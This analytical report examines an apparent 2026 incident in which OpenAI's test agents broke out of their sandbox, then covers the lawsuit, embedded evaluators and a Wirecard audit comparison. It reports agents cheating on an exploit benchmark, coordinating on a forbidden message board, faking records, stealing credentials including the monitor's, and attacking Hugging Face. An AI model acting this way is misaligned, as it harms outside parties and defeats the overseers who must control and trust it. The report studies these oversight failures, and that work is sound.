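OpenAI had some reason to suspect its own agents. They had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI says it has found no evidence connecting those agents with the July attack, and it doesn't say whether anyone noticed them at the time. But staff did know about the message board, the forbidden internet access and the takeover of the software store. Someone who knew all this and read Hugging Face's announcement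 might have thought of OpenAI's agents, though the people who made the enquiry on 17 July may have known none of it.

Hugging Face also had some of the evidence, and on 20 July it told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. If the two companies had compared their records in detail on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner. The attack on Hugging Face was already over by then, so an earlier discovery would mainly have helped with the clean-up and with protecting OpenAI's own systems.

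The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July, agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert that day. If agents can get the credentials for the monitor that watches them, one break-in could defeat both the sandbox and the monitor. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now wants its security controls to be independent of each other.

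### Safeguards off, and the defence of hindsight

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards, the same one Anthropic had for testing helpful-only versions of its models. But once the safeguards are off, only the sandbox and the monitors protect people outside.

After the attack, OpenAI measured what the missing safeguards would have done. When it gave models the instructions and software its customers use, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The review system it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. OpenAI presented these results partly as reassurance about its public products, but they also show how much protection it had given up without substituting anything of similar strength.

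The clearest example is a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. OpenAI already used such monitors, mainly on its internal coding agents and much less on research tests. It says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate about its own tool after studying the incident closely, so it may be too optimistic. Even so, it is hard to argue that nobody could have watched the agents, because OpenAI had the basic method and had not applied it to the most dangerous tests.

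The agents also had an unusual motive to cheat, because many of the tasks could not be done. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of the programs could not be exploited in the intended way. They hadn't made the tasks impossible on purpose, since it is often hard to tell whether a weakness can be exploited. But before the test, OpenAI could have considered the risk of giving impossible tasks to a model trained never to give up.

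OpenAI's main defence is that the early signals look clearer in hindsight, though it concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026) wrote more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

The hindsight defence has some merit. Investigators know which of the thousands of alerts mattered, but the people on duty did not. In May, a message board where agents asked each other for missing files may have looked like a curiosity, and in July the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. But the defence weakens with each discovery the responders made. By 5 July they had already found an administrator-level takeover, which was enough to show that the situation was serious. OpenAI also writes in the same report that cheating on tests affects every leading model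 and that it has studied the problem for a decade. It could hardly have been surprised that some agents would cheat, even if the scale was new.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They describe the terms of their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

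OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators reviewed date from 7 July or later. That period left out the first sighting in May, the training that shaped the model, and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans for repair.

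So the outside investigators could learn a lot about the agents but very little about the people who should have stopped them. None of the seven questions covered why the on-call staff let the test run on 27 June or who approved the restart. The fullest public account of those decisions is OpenAI's own, which METR and Redwood did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

They had good access, within limits. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They estimated that these records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13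 July. They also questioned nine researchers. They could not query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most of those active at the time joined anyway. They did so mainly to learn how the test was scored, and they were also inclined to help their peers.

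The investigators disclosed their dependence on OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. METR stated that, except as noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of its judgments in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry might have phrased some things differently.

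The investigators also relied on one of the models they were investigating. The records were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent description. The model's summary did not make the deception clear. METR found no case where GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

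The investigation would score lower for this on the substrate axis of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The evidence was also imperfect, because agents had faked parts of at least 7% of the records. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and they said they could have missed subtler ones. Thousands of messages support their main findings, so none of this makes those findings doubtful. But the absence of evidence for worse behaviour is less reassuring than it would be if an unrelated model had read the records.

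Up to August, nobody outside OpenAI had the power to examine its response to the warnings. The company gave METR and other evaluators longer-term access only in the autumn.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does have such powers. His office announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. On 16 November it sued two parts of the company, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

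The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The office says OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of misleading the public with promises of strict control and constant monitoring. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

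The state and OpenAI differ over how the company learned of the attack. The state says that, by OpenAI's own admission, the company discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitors deserve little credit in either version, because the alert came six days after the attack had ended and concerned different activity.

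California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It wants court orders, repayment, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count differently, but the orders and the surrendered profits probably matter more. The state also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the community shares, and wants a judge to make the company end it.

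The state has not named any executive, responder or on-call engineer as a defendant, although it has reserved places for up to 100 unidentified defendants. A company is a conglomerate in French's sense, so it can be held responsible for a failure before anyone establishes which employee was at fault. That makes the problem of many hands much easier for the court than for a philosopher, but it could also leave open which individuals were responsible, unless the lawsuit forces OpenAI to produce records of who knew what. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

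OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*), but no court has yet ruled on them.

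Anthropic and Meta disclosed comparable events after the attack, and METR mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. These cases support OpenAI's complaint of unequal treatment, but they are a weak answer to the charge of carelessness. Thompson rejects the excuse that others would have done the same, and a company is no less careless because its competitors are careless too. The comparison could also weaken OpenAI's defence that the danger was clear only in hindsight. If other labs had recognised the danger before July, OpenAI had more reason to recognise it as well. If they recognised it only because of what happened to Hugging Face, OpenAI's ignorance is easier to excuse, at least until its responders found the takeover on 5 July.

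## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so an outside evaluator who tests models just before release would not have tested it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

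A model can do harm while only its developer is using it. It might start running somewhere in the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the people and rules around the model. An evaluator can't learn by testing the model alone whether monitors cover every place it runs, or what staff do after an alarm. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. OpenAI had let outsiders test some early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these tests came before launches and mostly measured what a model could do.

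Apollo Research proposes embedding evaluators in the company. It has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do this work itself, but OpenAI's timeline supports the argument, since agents were already using a forbidden message board in May. Access alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's own staff had plenty of it, saw the message board and let the test continue.

### A warning in May

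Before the attack, METR had looked inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report examined what newly trained models could get away with before anyone outside the companies knew the models existed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, this was the first systematic study of the question. METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they pursue goals of their own, such as getting more computing power. METR researcher David Rein worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer and found several weaknesses a model could exploit.

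This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger was clear only in hindsight. The company had worked with METR on the study, which came out about a week before an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board. A minimal rogue deployment is much less serious than an attack on another company, and the team may never have read METR's report. But somebody at OpenAI knew that outsiders expected its models to be able to slip out of control on a small scale, and that person could have told the people running the tests what to look for.

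### The September pledges and the Accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September, saying that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published the principles it wanted evaluators to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was to allow time to fix a problem before the evaluator makes it public.

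President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

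The Accord is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that signed it and hired no outside evaluator would break a public promise, but no authority could penalise it for that. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the Accord binding.

### METR moves into Anthropic

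On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can require some redactions.

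Anthropic's two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and look for signs that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

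On 5 November, METR published its first detailed findings, which covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose AI builds better AI could advance faster than its safety work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

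METR's access to private documents also let it check what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's August public report described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement wasn't false, but readers couldn't tell from it how close to two the company thought the speed-up was. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

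In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So an embedded evaluator can publicly disagree with its host about something important. But the threshold is Anthropic's own, and METR's opinion does not force the company to act as if a model had crossed it.

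### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has the most detailed task. Its team of six will spend four months testing whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI has set out four claims for it to assess:

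1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teams do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's own use of them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect this.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, because a record with no attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have recorded an attempt.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, including searching for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test the monitors. Goodfire will study the computations inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz,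 2026) quotes the announcement that sets out these terms.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will start a six-week pilot in early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the laboratory's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each person Transluce sends.

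### Who checks what

The table sets out the main terms that the companies and their evaluators have announced.

| Evaluator and company | Scope | Access | Publication, redaction and delay | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Similar to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can say that it did | METR can publish its conclusion; Anthropic remains responsible for safety |
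| SecureBio at Anthropic | Specialises in biological risks | Less than METR's | More limited rights than METR's | Anthropic remains responsible for safety |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Less than METR's | More limited rights than METR's | Anthropic remains responsible for safety |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo Research can publish it and explain how redactions affect it |
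| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own tools | Publishes as it goes; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | OpenAI's researchers use it to improve safety |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; monitors, by preliminary agreement | Model snapshots, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | Publishes independently; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | OpenAI can ask for time before METR publishes it |
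| Transluce at OpenAI | The range and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their written reasoning, and selected tests and records | Editorial control, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and nothing on internal-only models | The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

All four evaluators at OpenAI are looking for roughly the same thing, a model that misbehaves without anyone noticing. Three of them examine training, and both Apollo Research and METR ask whether OpenAI's monitoring works. This overlap is useful if the evaluators tend to miss different faults. Goodfire looks inside the model, while the other three depend mostly on what models do and write. If a model learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, those three might all miss its misbehavior, but Goodfire might still find it.

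*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research centre GovAI, recommends that evaluators cover at least the monitoring of agents inside a company, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and the alignment of the models. The scopes at OpenAI cover alignment and monitoring, but none names permissions or security controls as its subject, although those controls failed before the Hugging Face attack.

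The scopes also don't cover what OpenAI's staff do after an alarm. An evaluator who had certified the monitor as excellent on the morning of 27 June would have been right, because the alert worked that day, but the test still went on. OpenAI now has a 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but the tasks it has announced for its evaluators don't include checking whether staff obey it.

Transluce might have helped with the flattering ChatGPT update, because it reviews which tests OpenAI runs and how good they are, and could have pointed out that none measured sycophancy. The embedded evaluators' scopes at OpenAI don't include biological weapons or hacking, though outside groups tested GPT-5's abilities in both areas before its release. Embedded evaluators don't need to repeat work that others already do, but someone has to keep a list of who does what, and at OpenAI the company keeps it.

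At Anthropic, by contrast, METR has enough access to examine almost anything, which makes it harder to say what it has a duty to examine. If a model caused harm through a weakness that METR could have examined but didn't, Anthropic might point to METR's presence, and METR could reply that its six people have to choose what to examine. OpenAI's narrow scopes avoid this dispute by limiting what the evaluators are responsible for. If a failure falls outside all the scopes, responsibility returns to OpenAI, which agreed to them.

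No evaluator has agreed to take responsibility for a whole model or a whole company. METR once explicitly rejected that role, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to audit anything or to provide meaningful accountability. Anthropic made the clearest statement about overall responsibility when it hired Accenture, writing, "The safety of our models remains our responsibility." This rightly keeps the company from shifting responsibility to its evaluators. But none of the steps in the table's last column obliges a company to stop training or delay a release, and a company that accepts responsibility is not accountable unless somebody else can impose consequences.

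The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is best placed to see everything at OpenAI. Transluce can take disputes to it directly and will give it an unredacted copy of the findings. If Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR also gave the committee their unredacted findings, it could compare them and notice what all four had left out. It would then have the duty that Thompson wanted overseers to have, and would find it hard to claim ignorance after a failure. The committee had no visible part in OpenAI's response to the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, so it would have to be much more active than it seems to have been.

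### One evaluator at two companies

Because METR works at both companies, it can judge their risks by one measure, even though each company describes its risks in its own terms. It can also apply what it learns about testing at one company to its work at the other, as long as it doesn't reveal secrets.

An evaluator that works at both companies may have the same blind spots at each. Suppose an evaluator misses one fault in ten, and models at both companies have the same fault. Two evaluators with unrelated blind spots would both miss it about one time in a hundred, while a single evaluator using the same method at both companies could miss it at both nearly one time in ten. The risk to either company alone is the same in both cases, but with two evaluators, if one misses the fault, the other will often find it and can alert the other company. The other evaluators reduce this danger, although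 Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce have agreements with OpenAI, so Anthropic may learn only what they publish.

The comparison between the two companies will also be less fair than it looks, because METR can investigate widely at Anthropic, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. If METR reports a serious problem at Anthropic and none at OpenAI, the reason might only be that it saw more at Anthropic. Readers who ignored this would be punishing the more open company, and other companies would learn to give evaluators less access.

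### Minimum conditions, and claims that can fail

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out what they wanted from embedded evaluation. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. They should have full editorial control, and no other significant business with the company.
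- Each company should have several evaluators with different expertise, and should encourage them to disclose where they disagree with one another and with its employees.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board and publish their evidence after a limited period for redaction.
- Companies should not retaliate against them for unflattering findings, and their funding should be safe if they produce some.
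- Their access should match that of highly privileged employees doing the same kind of work.

OpenAI's agreements meet the letter's demand for several evaluators but don't give them enough access. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter, and two months later Transluce accepted a pilot with less access than the letter calls for. Transluce may have reasoned that a limited pilot would lead to something better, since it and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

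The condition about disagreement would do the most to prevent a shared miss. Suppose Apollo Research finds no sign of subversion in OpenAI's training and METR finds several suspicious episodes. Someone who read only one report would get the wrong idea, whereas a published account of the disagreement would show where to look next. Readers could also use it to compare the evaluators' lists of faults and estimate how many they had all missed. A company that employs several evaluators but keeps them from comparing notes loses much of the benefit of having more than one.

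*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that the developer make specific claims about safety and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. For Heron, "our coding agent is safe" would be useless, but an evaluator could test the claim that "Heron does not delete files outside the folder a customer gives it," and one deleted backup outside that folder would refute it. The method would also make responsibility clearer. If the developer made that claim and the evaluator accepted it after a careless test, both would be at fault. If nobody made any claim about deleted files, anyone who read the list of claims before the launch could see the gap.

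A developer that writes the list can leave out the claim it is least sure of, so an evaluator needs to be able to add claims, or at least to publish which ones are missing.

Ajeya Cotra helped lead METR's Frontier Risk Report. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't usually make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test might only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

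Cotra's objection applies more strongly to confirming a claim than to refuting it. An evaluator can refute the claim that no model has attempted subversion with one clear example, but confirming it requires knowing how good the search was, and there is no settled method for judging that. Apollo Research's pilot should therefore be more informative if it finds something than if it finds nothing, and OpenAI should not treat finding nothing as confirmation that there was nothing to find.

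### Rules about whom evaluators may talk to

Critics of OpenAI's programme complain mainly that it offers much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's voluntary action and its choice of evaluators, but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge.

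The limits on conversation would matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator reading staff messages might have connected the two employees' reported emails to executives with what the responders found in June. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, its terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter an employee whose warning management has already rejected.

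Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Such a rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't print rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least know that a question remains open.

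OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is a fair defence of a first pilot, but a less convincing defence of the claim that the programme fulfils earlier commitments. It will be even less convincing if the second round is similar to the first.

Ties between evaluators and companies are another worry. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology. These ties don't show that anyone will soften a finding. But the overseers Thompson described needed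 both inside knowledge and independence, and these firms have more of the first than the second.

More access won't settle every question, either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and METR's experience at Anthropic supports it. METR found that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

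### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic had far more formal control over METR's earlier work for the company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

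METR had access to much more information for the November assessment but could share much less of it with readers. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It said some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything new in a report based on private access.

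Anthropic says the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the methods that produce it could make the danger worse, and a company that wants its rivals to slow down has good reason not to help them. But Anthropic decides which passages qualify, and an outsider might need those same passages to challenge METR's judgment or Anthropic's.

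Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland office, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

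## Wirecard, and rules that make one auditor answer for the whole

Investors also rely on auditors, who read contracts and bank records that the public can't see and then publish an opinion on a listed company's accounts. Finance has had a long time to work out who is responsible for that opinion, especially when several firms share the work, and AI evaluators could copy some of its rules. Its checks can also fail badly, as they did at Wirecard, a German card-payment processor.

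Wirecard said that partner companies handled payments in countries where it had no licence, and that trustees held large sums for it in bank accounts. On 22 June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion in those accounts probably did not exist. Three days later it filed for insolvency. The accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for about a decade.

### Who was checking Wirecard

EY was one of several reviewers. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body, examined companies' accounts, but only with their consent. BaFin, the public financial regulator, could ask the panel to examine a company, and could take over if the company refused to cooperate or rejected the panel's findings, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about the panel's work. A separate Auditor Oversight Body supervised the audit firms.

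After the collapse, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) investigated how the panel and BaFin had responded. The dates below come from its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020).

| Date | What people learned | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | The *Financial Times* questioned the accounts, and a whistleblower wrote to the panel | The panel finished examining the 2014 accounts and found no error |
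| January–February 2019 | The newspaper reported forged contracts in Singapore | BaFin asked the panel to examine the accounts for the first half of 2018, and banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months |
| March–April 2019 | The newspaper reported that three obscure partners produced almost all the profit | BaFin filed a criminal complaint against traders and two journalists; EY approved the 2018 accounts |
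| October 2019 | The newspaper reported that many of one partner's supposed customers had never heard of it | Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate; the panel decided to wait for the result |
| April 2020 | KPMG could not confirm that the partners' business or about €1 billion of payments into the trust accounts was real | The panel sent Wirecard more questions almost a month later |
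| June 2020 | The banks told EY that documents confirming the €1.9 billion were forgeries | EY told Wirecard and BaFin, and BaFin told the public prosecutor |

### Borrowed confidence

The panel knew about the articles of spring 2019 but did not discuss them internally, because other signs seemed reassuring. German newspapers gave the story little space and the share price barely moved. The Japanese investor SoftBank planned to put €900 million into Wirecard, and the panel assumed SoftBank had checked the company thoroughly. The panel also took BaFin's ban and its complaint against the journalists to mean that BaFin had reason to think the allegations were false. BaFin later called this a misunderstanding. Its complaint was about suspected market manipulation, which did not depend on whether the articles were true.

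Those signs were probably much weaker evidence together than they seemed. Newspapers, shareholders and SoftBank could all read EY's clean opinions and see BaFin acting against Wirecard's critics. If that reassured them, the panel was counting EY's and BaFin's confidence several times.

The panel had a better reason to wait for KPMG, which reportedly put 40 people and €10 million into its investigation, while the panel had only €400,000 a year for special examinations. But the panel did not ask for KPMG's contract until two months after the appointment, and received it a month after that, so for three months it could not know whether KPMG was investigating the right things. When the report arrived, the panel noted that KPMG had not concluded that the accounts were wrong. BaFin saw "red flags" but thought they might only mean bad bookkeeping. Both were too generous, because KPMG had asked for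 bank statements for about €1 billion and not received them, and a company can normally produce statements for its own money. A developer that can't produce the logs of a test should likewise not get the benefit of the doubt.

EY had useful information that never reached the panel directly. In a confidential report of April 2019, EY had pointed out inconsistencies in a law firm's investigation of the Singapore contracts. The panel needed Wirecard's permission to talk to EY. It asked on 1 April 2019, got no formal approval and did not ask again until 22 May 2020, so the panel and EY never spoke during the 17-month examination.

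BaFin, in turn, relied on the panel. It did not ask for a written progress report until after KPMG had finished, and in May 2020 it twice concluded that it had no substantial doubts about the panel's work. ESMA questioned whether BaFin knew enough to judge. Secrecy rules made this worse. In early 2019 an anonymous whistleblower sent BaFin a preliminary version of the law firm's report, which BaFin believed it could not pass on without the sender's consent. The Auditor Oversight Body could not tell the panel or BaFin that an auditor had broken the rules unless it had a concrete indication that particular accounts were wrong.

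The reviewers also shared a source of evidence, since the panel had to ask Wirecard for everything. *EY failed to check Wirecard bank statements for 3 years* (*Financial Times*, 2020) reported that EY relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself, without asking the bank in Singapore directly. This is a common-cause failure, because anyone who could forge those documents could deceive every reviewer who depended on them.

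### A disagreement over one word

None of the reviewers thought it was their job to uncover fraud by a company's top managers. The panel said it "reaches its limits" in such cases because it depended on documents from those managers. It thought BaFin should have taken over if it suspected fraud. BaFin replied that allegations of fraud gave it no legal ground to do so, and that parliament had created the panel partly in response to accounting scandals. BaFin also could not demand account information from banks, and it thought the public prosecutor should find out what had happened.

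The prosecutor had the necessary powers but relied on the panel and BaFin to report their suspicions. The panel reported suspected fraud only after it had also found an accounting error, because it did not want to accuse a company falsely. If top managers had committed the fraud, the panel had to find that error in documents those managers had supplied.

The panel and BaFin had discussed this problem on 1 October 2015, but they later disagreed about what they had decided. The panel said they had agreed that the system was not designed to investigate suspected crimes, while BaFin said they had agreed only that it was not designed to investigate them *fully*, which still left the panel responsible for the first steps. Both had a record of the meeting, yet they did not notice the difference for nearly five years. They might have noticed it sooner if they had worked through an imaginary case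 and said who would do what on the first day. Heron's reviewers could work through the case of a deleted backup in the same way.

EY had the clearest duty and the most direct power, because it could have refused to approve the accounts. It said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, and that even a thorough audit may not detect people who work together to deceive the auditor. That is true of many frauds, but auditors already knew about this kind. The Italian dairy company Parmalat had collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America said a letter confirming almost €4 billion in an account was a forgery. An auditor who had read about Parmalat should have checked with the bank, so by Thompson's test EY's ignorance looks negligent.

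The panel is easier to blame for not asking about the fraud than for not proving it. It could have examined the partners' business months earlier and pressed for a meeting with EY. BaFin had stronger powers but less information, partly because it had not asked for more. ESMA tried to allow for hindsight and concluded only that further work by the panel might have exposed the fraud earlier. It gave much of the credit to journalists who kept asking questions. These journalists had no duty to check the accounts and no power over Wirecard, and BaFin had reported two of them to the prosecutor.

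### Sanctions, reform and lawsuits

The Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found that auditors had breached their professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest companies. It could not legally publish names, but the firm was EY, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

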